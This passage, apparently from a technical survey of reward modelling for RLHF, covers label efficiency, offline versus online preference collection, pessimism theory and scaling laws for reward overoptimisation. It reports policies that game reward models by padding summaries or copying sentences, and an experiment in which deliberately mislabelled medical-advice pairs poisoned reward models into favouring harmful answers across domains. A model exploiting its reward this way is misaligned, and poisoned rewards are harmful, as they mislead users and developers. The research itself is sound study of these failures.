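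More labels can't fix every error of this kind. Suppose summary X is better than Y, and Y is better than Z. Annotators prefer X to Y 60% of the time, X to Z 60% of the time, and Y to Z 88% of the time, because Z's faults are obvious only next to Y. The majority is right about every pair. But even with unlimited labels, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison gives Y the highest score, because Y's wide margin over Z outweighs its narrow loss to X.

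The distortion may be modest in practice. Xing looked for such inconsistencies in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers. About 4.2% of the variation in the log odds was cyclic, meaning no single scale could represent it. The expected share from sampling noise alone was 2.5% (p = 0.008). The excess is consistent with uneven attention, but it could also come from combining votes by different people on different prompts.

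### Getting more from each label

Tao and colleagues' main proposal is LENS, a method for multiplying a small set of comparisons without writing any new text. It works on the vectors that the language model computes for each response:

1. A small network called a variational autoencoder learns to compress each vector and then reconstruct it. An extra term in its loss pushes preferred and rejected responses apart.
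2. LENS adds a little random noise to the compressed versions and reconstructs them, which gives new vectors close to the originals.
3. It pairs vectors from the preferred responses with vectors from the rejected ones.
4. The reward model trains on the original and synthetic pairs together.

The usual alternative is to have a language model write new responses and a well-trained reward model label them. The table compares the two approaches using the same best-of-16 test as before.

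| Training data | Conversations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 comparisons, small network | 1.43 | 0.78 |
| Eight times the data, with new written responses and full training | 1.93 | 1.23 |
| Eight times the data, with LENS | 2.20 | 1.48 |

LENS also took 0.2 hours to generate its data, compared with 3.6 hours for the written responses. With far too little noise, the synthetic vectors add almost no variety, and with far too much, they no longer resemble real responses. Both extremes lowered the score on conversations.

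The synthetic pairs contain no new information about what people want. If none of the 1,000 real comparisons involves a false summary, none of the synthetic ones will either. The synthetic pairs probably help by teaching the reward model to give similar scores to similar vectors, much as Wu and colleagues' paraphrases did. The scores also come from another reward model rather than from readers. Adding real comparisons, up to 50,000, still improved the results.

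Afzali and colleagues use human labels to train a cheap annotator. Their method, CW-PO, first fits a small reward model to 30% of a dataset's human comparisons. In one case this model is OPT-125M, with only 125 million parameters. It then labels the other 70%, and a larger language model trains on those labels. For this last step, they mostly use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons directly, without a reward model to score new text. Each comparison gets the weight

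2(σ(gap) − 0.5),

where the gap is the difference between the small model's two scores. A gap of 0.8 gets a weight of 0.38, and a gap of 0.1 gets only 0.05, so close calls have little influence.

The next table shows how often a separate reward model preferred the trained policy's response to that of the same policy before this training.

| Policy and data | All human labels | CW-PO with 30% |
|---|---|---|
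| OPT-1.3B, HH-RLHF | 71.9% | 69.9% |
| OPT-1.3B, Reddit summaries | 54.2% | 59.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HH-RLHF | 72.7% | 75.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Reddit summaries | 63.4% | 64.4% |

CW-PO did better in three of the four cases, although its small annotators agreed with only about 64% of the HH-RLHF human labels they were tested on. One possible reason is that a fitted model applies the same standard to every pair, while human labels include many one-off mistakes. Another is that the judge was also a reward model and might share the small annotators' biases.

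Afzali and colleagues also report that CW-PO with 20% of the labels beat training on all of them, 70.3% to 69.7%. They ran each experiment only once, so this difference is too small to mean much. The method makes a large set of labels cheaper, but 20% of HH-RLHF is still 34,000 comparisons, so the result doesn't show that a few thousand would be enough.

Another approach is to choose the most informative pairs. Qi and colleagues used a language model already trained with DPO to score both responses in every pair from four datasets. A response's score is β log(π/π₀), where π and π₀ are its probabilities after and before DPO. They kept the 10% of pairs where the preferred response's score minus the other's was smallest. These pairs should change a reward model most, since the Bradley–Terry loss gives more weight to unexpected labels.

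They tested this by fitting a 2-billion-parameter reward model to each selection and measuring its accuracy on the original *RewardBench*.

| Dataset | All pairs | Hardest 10% | Random 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP (385,000 pairs) | 70.1% | 70.6% | 68.8% |
| RLHFlow (100,000) | 75.6% | 75.2% | 73.9% |
| Skywork (77,000) | 78.1% | 75.9% | 71.9% |
| UltraFeedback (61,000) | 73.9% | 73.3% | 70.2% |

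Reward models trained on the hardest tenth of each dataset did nearly as well as those trained on all of it, and on ordinary chat questions they did better for three of the four datasets. The full datasets gave the best results on reasoning. Training on a random tenth lost only one to six points, so the other 90% of the labels added relatively little.

This may be consistent with Gooding and Mansoor's finding that low-agreement pairs were the least useful, because a pair that is difficult for a model can be easy for people. Such a pair shows a gap in what the model has learned, while a pair that people disagree on may have no right answer.

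Qi and colleagues' method doesn't reduce the amount of annotation, because it needs the labels to determine which response should score higher. It can also select mislabelled pairs, since they look difficult. To save on labels, a developer would have to choose pairs before anyone judged them, for example by picking those with the closest scores. Close scores could also mean that two responses are equally good, so annotators would waste some of their effort.

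A reward model with fewer parameters doesn't necessarily need fewer labels. In *Tiny Reward Models*, Pan (2025) trained separate 400-million-parameter models for chat, reasoning and safety. The chat model used the most data, about 182,500 pairs, but was the least accurate of the three. It scored 78.8% on *RewardBench*, compared with 89.7% for a 70-billion-parameter model. The small reasoning model slightly beat the large model, 91.2% to 90.6%. The comparison isn't exact because Pan's models take both responses as input at once, but the gap was widest on chat, the most open-ended task. Pan suggests that the larger model benefited from earlier training on conversations, and further training of this kind raised the small chat model's accuracy to 83.9%.

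### Why general-purpose reward models use so many

The evidence that small sets are enough comes mostly from narrow tasks, such as translating talks, summarising news or Reddit posts, and giving stories a particular tone. In these tasks, annotators judge one kind of text by a fairly stable standard, and the policy then generates the same kind of text. Sets of tens of thousands to millions of pairs are mainly for chatbots. A general-purpose reward model has to score recipes, apologies, proofs and medical advice, and a label for one may be of little use for another. Millions of pairs may be more than such a model needs, as Qi and colleagues' results suggest, but a few thousand would leave many kinds of request with no examples.

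A small set also leaves less protection against bad labels. Puri and Prakash showed how much damage bad labels can do. They trained two finished Skywork-Reward-V2 models a little further on 1,000 synthetic pairs, each with a sound and a harmful answer to a request for medical advice, and the label always favoured the harmful one. For example, a parent asks what to do after a two-year-old's first seizure. The sound answer is to see a doctor that day, while the "preferred" answer says there is usually no need to hurry. A second version used financial advice.

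The researchers then tested the models on 799 new pairs from eight areas, including law, sport and relationships. Before this training, the Llama-based model never preferred the harmful answer. After training on the medical pairs, it preferred the harmful answer 88% of the time, and after training on the financial pairs, more than 95%. Researchers had previously seen this spread from one area to others in language models, and call it emergent misalignment. Training on the same pairs had less effect on the language models that the reward models were built from.

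The result partly supports the case for small sets. A thousand labels changed the reward model's preferences across eight areas, presumably because it already distinguished sound advice from harmful advice and training only had to reverse the scores. But its earlier training on 26 million pairs did little to prevent the change. The thousand labels were consistently wrong, unlike ordinary annotators' mistakes. Random errors would partly cancel out, but a shared bias, such as a preference for reassuring answers, would be more like these labels.

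Even harmless labels narrowed the gap between the model's scores for sound and harmful advice. After Puri and Prakash trained it on 1,000 medical pairs that favoured the politer of two sound answers, it still scored sound advice higher in about 90% of the test pairs, but the average lead shrank from 37 points to 3. Nobody has yet shown how these reward models would affect a policy trained on them. The corrupted versions would be easy to overlook, because their overall accuracy on *RewardBench 2* fell only from 83.8% to about 79%, which was still higher than that of the unmodified Qwen-based model.

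## Fitting the reward model offline

When a reward model is fitted offline, all the labels are collected before policy training. This is less restrictive than offline reinforcement learning, in which the policy also learns only from a fixed collection of text.

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) put more than 40 dialogue models on a website, let people chat with them, and logged 14,232 pairs of a user's message and a chatbot's reply. They then trained new policies on the log, without further conversations with people. The rewards were handcrafted formulas, mostly based on users' reactions, such as the number of times a user typed "ha".

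The policies were trained with Q-learning, which estimates how much future reward will follow from each possible next word. The estimates are poor for words that the log rarely contains in a given context, and the algorithm favours the word with the highest estimate, so it tends to pick words whose value it has overestimated. A chatbot still talking to people would try such a word, get a disappointing reaction and lower its estimate, but one trained on a fixed log can't make that correction. With basic Q-learning, the chatbot learned to ask a question in every turn and fill every reply to the 30-token limit, with phrases like "where did you say to me?"

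Jaques and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to use the lowest of several estimates made with random parts of the network switched off. The other was a KL penalty for moving away from a pretrained dialogue model. People rated the chatbots on five seven-point scales. The average total was 11.9 for the basic version, 11.1 with the lowest estimate, and 14.0 for a version with the KL penalty. Even the improved chatbots were not rated higher for quality than the pretrained model.

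A reward model fitted offline avoids part of this problem, since it can score anything the policy writes. But its scores can still be wrong for text unlike the labelled samples, and training will push the policy toward text that the model scores too highly.

### Offline, batched and online collection

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls RLHF offline if developers have only a dataset of preferences collected in advance, and online if they can collect more as they go. Batched collection is a compromise between the two.

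| Schedule | Source of the responses that annotators compare | When developers fit the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting policy or other existing models | Once, before policy training |
| Batched | The policy at the end of the previous round | Once per round, leaving it fixed while the policy trains |
| Online | The current policy | Repeatedly, while the policy trains |

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) points out that under offline collection, the reward model does not influence the data it learns from. Under the other two schedules, it influences the policy, which then generates the next texts for annotators to compare. Some researchers call PPO online even when the reward model is fixed, because the policy generates its own training text. Here, "online" refers only to how the labels are collected.

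### Why scores fail on unfamiliar text

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it later has to handle. Suppose annotators compare summaries of the bridge story that are 10 to 20 words long and usually prefer the longer ones, which have room to mention who can still cross. Suppose also that the true quality of a summary of L words is L/10 − L²/500, which rises up to 25 words and then falls as further words add only padding. A simple reward model that adds a fixed amount per word might learn the score 0.4 + 0.04L.

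| Length in words | True quality | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 15 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 25 | 1.25 | 1.40 |
| 50 | 0.00 | 2.40 |

The reward model's score is off by at most about 0.05 for summaries of 10 to 20 words, but at 50 words it is a poor guess. A policy trained on this reward will write longer and longer summaries. Past 25 words, the summaries will get worse while their scores keep rising, which researchers call overoptimisation.

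Labels for summaries of 20 to 30 words would help. True quality is 1.20 at both ends of that range, so the best line there is flat, and the policy would gain no reward by writing more. More comparisons of short summaries wouldn't help, because the line already fits them about as well as a line can. A neural network can fit a curve, but labels for short summaries still don't determine its shape at longer lengths.

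### Continuing stories

Ziegler and colleagues compared offline and online collection. In their style tasks, GPT-2 read 32 to 64 tokens from a book and wrote the next 24. Annotators picked the most positive and happy of four continuations in one task, and the most vividly descriptive in the other. The researchers then tested the policies on 1,024 new excerpts, with three annotators voting on each. The table shows how often the annotators preferred the policy trained with 5,000 offline labels.

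| Compared with | Positive | Descriptive |
|---|---|---|
| The untuned model | 88% | 86% |
| A policy trained on a sentiment classifier | 77% | – |
| A policy trained with 20,000 offline labels | 48% | 47% |
| A policy trained with 5,000 online labels | 50% | 48% |

Neither quadrupling the number of labels nor collecting them online made a clear difference. The win over the sentiment classifier is evidence for human labels, but the classifier was trained on Amazon reviews, so it was also scoring fiction without having been trained on it.

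These tasks limited distribution shift. The researchers adjusted the KL penalty during training to hold the divergence at about 10 for positive continuations and 6 for descriptive ones. The length was fixed, so the policy couldn't learn to write longer text. The untuned model also wrote some cheerful continuations, so annotators saw examples of what the policy would later write more often.

### Summarising articles and posts

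For summaries of news articles and Reddit posts, Ziegler and colleagues compared 60,000 offline labels with 60,000 online ones. In the online version, they fitted the reward model before training and refitted it 19 times, always from scratch on all the labels so far. They collected labels faster at the start, when the policy was changing most. If N₀ is the initial number of labels and N the final number, the target after a fraction t of training was

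N₀ + (N − N₀)(1 − (1 − t)²).

Halfway through training, they therefore had three-quarters of the additional labels.

Annotators preferred the online policy's summaries to the offline policy's for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit.) The researchers found that the offline policy's summaries of Reddit posts were often inaccurate. Online collection probably helped, since it won on both datasets, but the size of the advantage is uncertain because training runs varied considerably and repeating them with human labels was expensive. On Reddit, for example, the online policy with 60,000 labels lost to one with 30,000, 40% to 60%. The researchers warn that the online policy's lead in ROUGE scores could also be largely noise.

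The winning policy had mostly learned to copy, reproducing whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news. Copying made it accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries contained only claims that the source supported, compared with 6 from each dataset for the untuned model. The policy also copied selectively. It began 78% of its news summaries with the article's first three words, but only 1% when the article opened with a tag such as "Winner:". The untuned model rarely copied such openings either, so the reward model may not be the reason.

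Annotators preferred the policy's summaries to the human-written references 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% on news. But they preferred the first three sentences of the source to the policy's summaries, by 55% to 45% on Reddit and 60% to 40% on news. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some annotators looked for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy. The annotators' instructions penalised false statements but not copying.

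The agreement rates fit this explanation. On Reddit, two annotators picked the same summary out of four 46% of the time and two researchers did so 61% of the time, but an annotator and a researcher agreed only 38% of the time. Annotators may therefore have shared a standard that the researchers did not. The difference between 46% and 38% is small, though, and the paper's main text gives 46% as the agreement between researchers and annotators. Online collection can't correct a problem like this, because annotators would apply the same shortcut to the new summaries.

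Even with online labels, the researchers wrote part of the reward by hand. They showed annotators only continuations with a full stop between tokens 16 and 24, and summaries with a line break between tokens 55 and 75, so that the text could end at a natural place. The reward model therefore had no labels for other outputs, so during training the researchers gave these a fixed score of −1, one standard deviation below the untuned model's average.

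### The practical costs of online collection

Ziegler and colleagues preferred batched collection after the experiment. Their online system had to gather labels, fit the reward model and train the policy at the same time, and a bug in any of these could break the whole run. They often had to switch back to offline training to find a fault. Quality control was also worse, because by the time they identified a careless annotator, they might already have trained the reward model on that person's labels.

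This also affects the comparison with offline collection. The researchers had expected to need online labels, so they collected the offline ones under the same demand for fast answers. Offline labels from annotators with more time might have done better.

Collecting labels during training has the advantage that people see what the policy is writing. In one run, a bug reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. Annotators had been told to reject sexually explicit text, so the reversed reward soon trained the policy to write only that. The researchers were asleep when this happened, and they later suggested letting any annotator stop a run.

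With batched collection, the developer freezes the reward model, trains the policy, and then collects labels for the policy's new outputs. The developer has time to check each batch and can debug the reward model without running the rest of the system. Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI used this schedule in their later work on Reddit summaries.

### Coverage and pessimism

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) explains mathematically how a well-fitted reward model can mislead a policy. It studies a reward model that computes a weighted sum of fixed features, as when a developer trains only the output layer. With enough comparisons, the usual Bradley–Terry fit accurately predicts the reward gap between responses that differ in ways annotators often judged, but it can be far off for differences that rarely came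 up.

In a simple example, the reward model gives each summary its own score. Annotators compare A, the 19-word summary, with the 10-word E 1,000 times, and prefer A 700 times. The best estimate of A's lead over E is ln(700/300), or 0.85, with a standard error of 0.07. They compare G, a rambling 80-word summary, with E only four times, and prefer G three times. The best estimate of G's lead over E is ln 3, or 1.10, with a standard error of 1.15. A policy that maximises the estimated reward will write G because its estimated lead is larger, even though that estimate is much less certain.

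Three wins out of four are weak evidence. If people preferred G to E only 40% of the time, G would win at least three of four comparisons 18% of the time. With 20 such rambling summaries, there is a 98% chance that at least one would do this well. A policy that can write any of them will end up writing one that did well by chance.

Pessimism means scoring each response at the low end of the range consistent with the labels. Subtracting two standard errors gives A a lead of 0.71 and puts G 1.21 below E, so a pessimistic policy chooses A. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible responses and prove that maximising the ordinary estimate loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons the developer collects. With the pessimistic estimate, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

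Pessimism works only if the labels have good coverage, which means that the comparisons are informative about the responses a good policy would write. In simplified form, the loss is at most

C κ √((d + ln(1/δ))/n),

where d is the number of features, δ is the probability that the guarantee fails, and C is a constant. The coverage coefficient κ is large if the best responses differ from ordinary ones in ways that few of the labelled pairs did. If κ is ten times larger, the same guarantee takes about a hundred times as many comparisons. Bad responses don't need coverage, because pessimism gives them low scores anyway.

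If the labels don't cover the best policy, a similar guarantee holds relative to any policy they do cover. A pessimistic policy can therefore find the best kind of summary that annotators have judged, but it may miss a better kind that they haven't. In the earlier example, where the best length was 25 words, pessimism would probably keep the policy near 20 if there were no labels for summaries longer than 20 words.

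Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm may not be directly usable with a neural network. They regard the KL penalty as a practical substitute because it keeps the policy near text that the labels are likely to cover. The substitute is crude because the penalty depends on how much more likely a text has become, not on how many similar texts annotators have judged. Their theory also assumes that the features never change and that the policy always writes the top-scoring response, and they tested it only on small simulated problems. Still, the theory suggests that the next labels to collect are comparisons of responses that differ in ways the existing labels don't cover.

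### Correcting old labels

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that a single offline fit can stay wrong even with unlimited labels if the reward model, like the straight line in the length example, can't represent human preferences exactly. The best fit for the starting policy's text is then generally not the best fit for the trained policy's text.

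Their solution is to refit the reward model on the old labels with new weights, called importance weights. A pair's weight is

(π(y₁ | x)/π₀(y₁ | x)) × (π(y₂ | x)/π₀(y₂ | x)),

where π is the current policy, π₀ is the starting policy, and y₁ and y₂ are the two responses. If both have become three times as likely, the pair counts nine times as much. In the length example, this would give more influence to any longer summaries among the labels. It can't help if there are none.

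Ackermann and colleagues tested the method with a large reward model in place of human annotators and judges. On Reddit summaries, two refits raised the win rate against the reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6% for a 1-billion-parameter policy and from 64.9% to 79.8% for a 6.9-billion-parameter policy. On short chatbot replies, the smaller policy's win rate rose only from 21.3% to 24.5%.

The new weights may not explain most of this gain. After each refit, the researchers also began measuring the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one, which let the policy move further. In a separate single-run test, the standard method scored 59.6%, changing only the KL reference gave 67.5%, and the full method gave 71.7%. Nearly two-thirds of the improvement came without refitting. The weights were also much closer to equal than the theory requires, because the researchers raised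 each one to the power 0.001 to stop a few pairs from dominating. This turns a weight of a million into about 1.01.

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) also adapts a reward model to the policy's current outputs during PPO and reports that this speeds up training.

### Collecting new labels

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of batched collection with a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the annotator. In each round, the annotator compared responses that the current policy had written for 1,000 instructions. They trained a much smaller reward model on these comparisons and used its scores to train a 410-million-parameter policy. The KL penalty was very weak, so the policy could move far from the reference policy.

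In the first round, the policy's true reward collapsed once its KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, the true reward stayed positive even at high divergence. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

Pooling the labels from every round gave the best results, but it also gave the last reward model four times as many labels as the first. Reward models trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons still did much better than the first one, so fresh labels helped by themselves too. Wolf and colleagues did not test collecting all 4,000 labels on the starting policy's text.

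Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable option. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover once they had learned to exploit an early reward model, even when a new batch of feedback had produced a better one.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger benefit from online labels. The study trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 varied prompts, including writing, summarisation, maths and coding. A larger reward model trained on real human feedback simulated the annotators. The researchers compared collecting labels offline, collecting them in batches of 25,600 comparisons, and updating online after every 64 comparisons. All the alternatives beat offline collection, and the best matched the performance of 200,000 offline labels with fewer than 20,000.

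That method also chose which responses to compare. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 responses, and 100 small networks on top of the reward model each predicted the annotator's choice for every pair. The annotator judged the pair on which the predictions varied most. When the prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative, for example, the method would choose the pair "positive" and "Neutral." over the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", since the reward model would learn very little from a choice between the last two. This applies the advice to collect labels where coverage is poor.

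The tenfold saving therefore comes from a combination of fresh text, well-chosen pairs and a different training procedure. Policies trained with earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed, which the researchers fixed by adding a small positive constant to each training signal. They also estimate that a million online labels would match a billion offline ones, but this extrapolates well beyond the data. The simulated annotator answers instantly and makes no careless mistakes, so the experiment leaves out the problems that discouraged Ziegler and colleagues from online collection.

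Developers of commercial systems seem to favour collecting feedback in batches. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that production training is rarely a single pass, as developers keep updating both preferences and reward models. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of a Meta chatbot that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After deploying each version, the team collected new conversations and human judgements, refitted the reward models and trained the next version. Seven of the eight versions they tested on the public increased engagement.

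They didn't test a fixed reward model, and engagement is not the same as quality, so this is weak evidence that refitting was responsible. Annotators had to mark replies that repeated a pattern from other replies or conversations. A policy can start repeating a pattern during training, and labels collected beforehand may contain no examples of it, which is one reason to keep collecting labels from people.

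### When one fit is enough

Fitting the reward model once, offline, can be enough when the final policy produces text similar to the labelled samples. The style tasks met this condition because the length was fixed, the researchers kept the KL divergence low, and the untuned model already produced good examples. Best-of-n sampling often meets this condition too, because every response comes from the starting policy.

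Fitting the reward model only once is riskier for summaries, and especially for general chatbots, because training can change the length, accuracy and habits of the model's writing in ways that the first labels don't cover. The evidence favours collecting at least one more batch of labels, though most of the recent experiments used simulated annotators. Fully online collection may save more labels, but only if the developer can check label quality quickly.

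After training a policy, a developer can check whether the reward model is still accurate by having people compare about 400 pairs of the new policy's responses. That is enough to measure the reward model's accuracy to within about five percentage points. If accuracy is close to what it was on the starting policy's text, the old labels are probably still adequate. If it has dropped sharply, the developer can add the 400 comparisons to the next batch of training labels.

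## How far a reward model can be optimised

The padded summaries in the previous section's length example are one case of overoptimisation. Overoptimisation starts when the proxy reward, the score that training raises, keeps rising while the gold reward, the quality it should track, begins to fall. When Stiennon and colleagues optimised summaries harder against an early reward model, people liked the summaries more at first and then less. Eventually, the model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

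### When the errors are only noise

In the simplest case, the proxy reward for a response is X + Z, where X is the gold reward and Z is a random error that has nothing to do with X. Suppose both are normally distributed around zero with the same variance, and a response scores 3. X and Z are interchangeable here, so each contributes 1.5 on average. Half of the apparent gain is noise. If the variances differ, the expected gold reward for a response with score u is

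E[X | X + Z = u] = u × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

With a noise variance one-third that of the gold reward, for example, three-quarters of the gain would be real.

This kind of noise can't make quality fall, because the fraction is the same at every score. A response that scores 4 is still half a point better on average than one that scores 3, so more optimisation always improves quality, though by less than the increase in score. Quality can fall only if the noise has a different distribution or the errors depend on the text, as in the length example, where the summaries with the highest scores were also the most overrated.

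### The 2022 experiments with a gold model

Finding the turning point requires measuring quality at many levels of optimisation, which would take an enormous number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses to a broad range of instructions, always preferring the response it scored higher. They kept 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and recorded the rewards from both the proxy and the gold model. All the models were versions of GPT-3, which is now several generations old.

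The gold reward rose and then fell, both with best-of-n sampling and with reinforcement learning. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fit the gold reward well:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficient α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it. Both values depend on the method and the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). In a made-up example with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at a KL divergence of 6.25, or the best of about 1,400 responses. Raising β to 0.4 moves the peak to 1.56, or the best of about 12, and halves the highest gold reward.

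Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted when they tested it up to n = 60,000. This makes it more convincing than a formula fitted only to existing data. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right near the start of training.

The averages don't show how much results vary between prompts. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 responses, a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", which had a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. From 100 responses, it picked a remark about tornadoes, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. From 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, with a gold reward of 0.55, slightly above the sponge answer's. Most people would rate the sponge answer higher, so the gold reward is also an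 imperfect measure of quality.

Larger proxies were safer to optimise against because β fell smoothly as their parameter count grew. The size of the policy mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one because it started with a higher gold reward, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues tried only these two policy sizes.

More labels also raised the gold reward and narrowed the gap between the two rewards, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. The researchers compared four passes over 2,000 comparisons with one pass over 8,000 to check whether the proxies just needed more training steps.

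| Training data | Loss on held-out comparisons |
|---|---|
| None (guessing) | 0.693 |
| 2,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.686 |
| 2,000 comparisons, four passes | 0.684 |
| 8,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.655 |

Training on more comparisons raised the gold reward substantially, but making extra passes over the same small set did not change it.

The threshold probably doesn't apply everywhere. Gooding and Mansoor's reward models beat ROUGE-1 on news summaries after 2,000 comparisons, and Tao and colleagues got useful ones from 1,000. Those studies used narrower tasks or newer starting models. Gao and colleagues also found it odd that larger proxies didn't pass the threshold much earlier than small ones, a finding that contradicted other results inside OpenAI.

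Their formula also gives a rough estimate of how much collecting fresh labels helps. If developers refit the reward model over k rounds and α and β stay the same in each, the final gold reward rises by βd ln k. Going from one round to two would therefore help as much as going from two to four. This is consistent with the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, in which most of the improvement came in the early rounds.

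### A ceiling set by the number of labels

Gao and colleagues could not find a neat formula for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one in September 2026 from a simplified model of the problem. It has a large pool of possible responses, whose gold rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Each response suits a given prompt with probability p. Someone compares M pairs of responses without knowing which prompt will come up, and the policy then picks a suitable response while keeping its KL divergence from the starting policy within a budget K. Its average gain over the starting policy is at most

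σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, so the proof has two parts.

1. **The KL budget.** For any t > 0, a standard inequality gives t × gain ≤ K + ln E₀[exp(t(R − μ))], where R is the gold reward of the chosen response, μ is the average gold reward, and E₀ is the average under the starting policy. For normally distributed rewards the last term is at most t²σ²/2, so the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2. This is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).
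2. **The labels.** M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM of these suit the new prompt. The labels carry no information about any other response, so picking one of those gains nothing on average. At best, the policy knows the exact quality of the 2pM suitable responses and picks the top one. The best of N normal draws exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 ln N). Allowing the policy to fall back on an unlabelled response adds 1 to the count, which gives σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

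Aouad and colleagues also prove that well-chosen comparisons can achieve a gain within a constant factor of this ceiling, even with noisy labels.

The next table gives the ceiling for p = 0.01, an arbitrary value. The third column shows roughly how many responses best-of-n sampling would have to draw before the labels became the limit.

| Comparisons | ln(1 + 2pM) | n at which labels become the limit | Ceiling on the gain |
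|---|---|---|---|
| 260 | 1.82 | 16 | 1.91σ |
| 2,500 | 3.93 | 140 | 2.80σ |
| 60,000 | 7.09 | 3,300 | 3.77σ |

A gain of 2.80σ would make the policy's average response as good as the best one in 400 from the starting policy, and a gain of 3.77σ would make it as good as the best one in 12,000. Collecting 24 times as many labels raises the ceiling on the gain by only about a third, and a policy must move far enough from its starting point to benefit. Best-of-16 sampling has a KL divergence of 1.84, which limits its gain to 1.92σ. More labels can't raise that limit, but having fewer than about 260 would lower it.

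These ceilings are consistent with the results of Gao and colleagues, whose reward models were close to guessing with several times as many comparisons, because a ceiling limits the gain but doesn't guarantee one. A reward model that has learned nothing produces no gain, which is below every ceiling in the table. The proof also assumes that the policy has access to the exact quality of every response in the comparisons, whereas a real label only indicates which of two responses won, and a real reward model has to infer from the text why one response beat another.

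Another problem is that nobody can measure p from a dataset. Aouad and colleagues call it a "stylized" measure of how well preferences carry over from one prompt to another. With p = 0.001, the 260 comparisons would become 2,600, which is close to Gao's threshold, but only by coincidence. In the simplified model, labels also give no information about responses that nobody compared, whereas a real reward model may learn from a few hundred pairs that false summaries are bad and apply this to new summaries. The ceiling is therefore a poor guide to how many labels a particular project needs. Its shape is more useful, because it implies that each further gain takes many more labels than the last.

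Aouad and colleagues tested this shape with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they found the best-of-n setting with the highest gold reward on 128 new prompts, trying values of n up to 8,192. They then fitted the peaks with a + b·f(M) for four choices of f. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, the formulas explained these shares of the variation:

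| Formula | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| √(ln M) | 99.2% |
| ln M | 99.0% |
| √M | 80.3% |
| M | 57.1% |

The experiment clearly rules out growth proportional to M or √M, but it hardly distinguishes √(ln M) from ln M for this proxy. With the two larger proxies and noiseless labels, √(ln M) fitted significantly better. With noisy labels, where about a third of the preferences were reversed, √(ln M) explained 94.7% to 96.3% of the variation for the two smaller proxies, and ln M fitted the smallest one slightly better. The fits also don't test the height of the ceiling, because a and b were free to take any value.

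The researchers added labels by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Some of the improvement may have come from the wider range of prompts, and spreading the same number of comparisons over more prompts might have given a different curve. The researchers also selected the best n using the gold reward, which a developer can't do without more human judgements.

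### What a stand-in for people can miss

Both studies used a model in place of people. This made thousands of measurements affordable, but a reward model may be easier for another reward model to imitate than a crowd of annotators would be. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which developed simulated annotators for this kind of research, also trained policies on the preferences of 16 crowdworkers and had people judge the results. As optimisation increased, the policies' win rates rose and then fell. When a single GPT-4 prompt supplied both the training labels and the final judgements, win rates did not fall, and best-of-1,024 sampling looked much better than PPO. With human labels and human judges, PPO did better, with a win rate of 55% against the reference model, compared with 51% for best-of-1,024 sampling.

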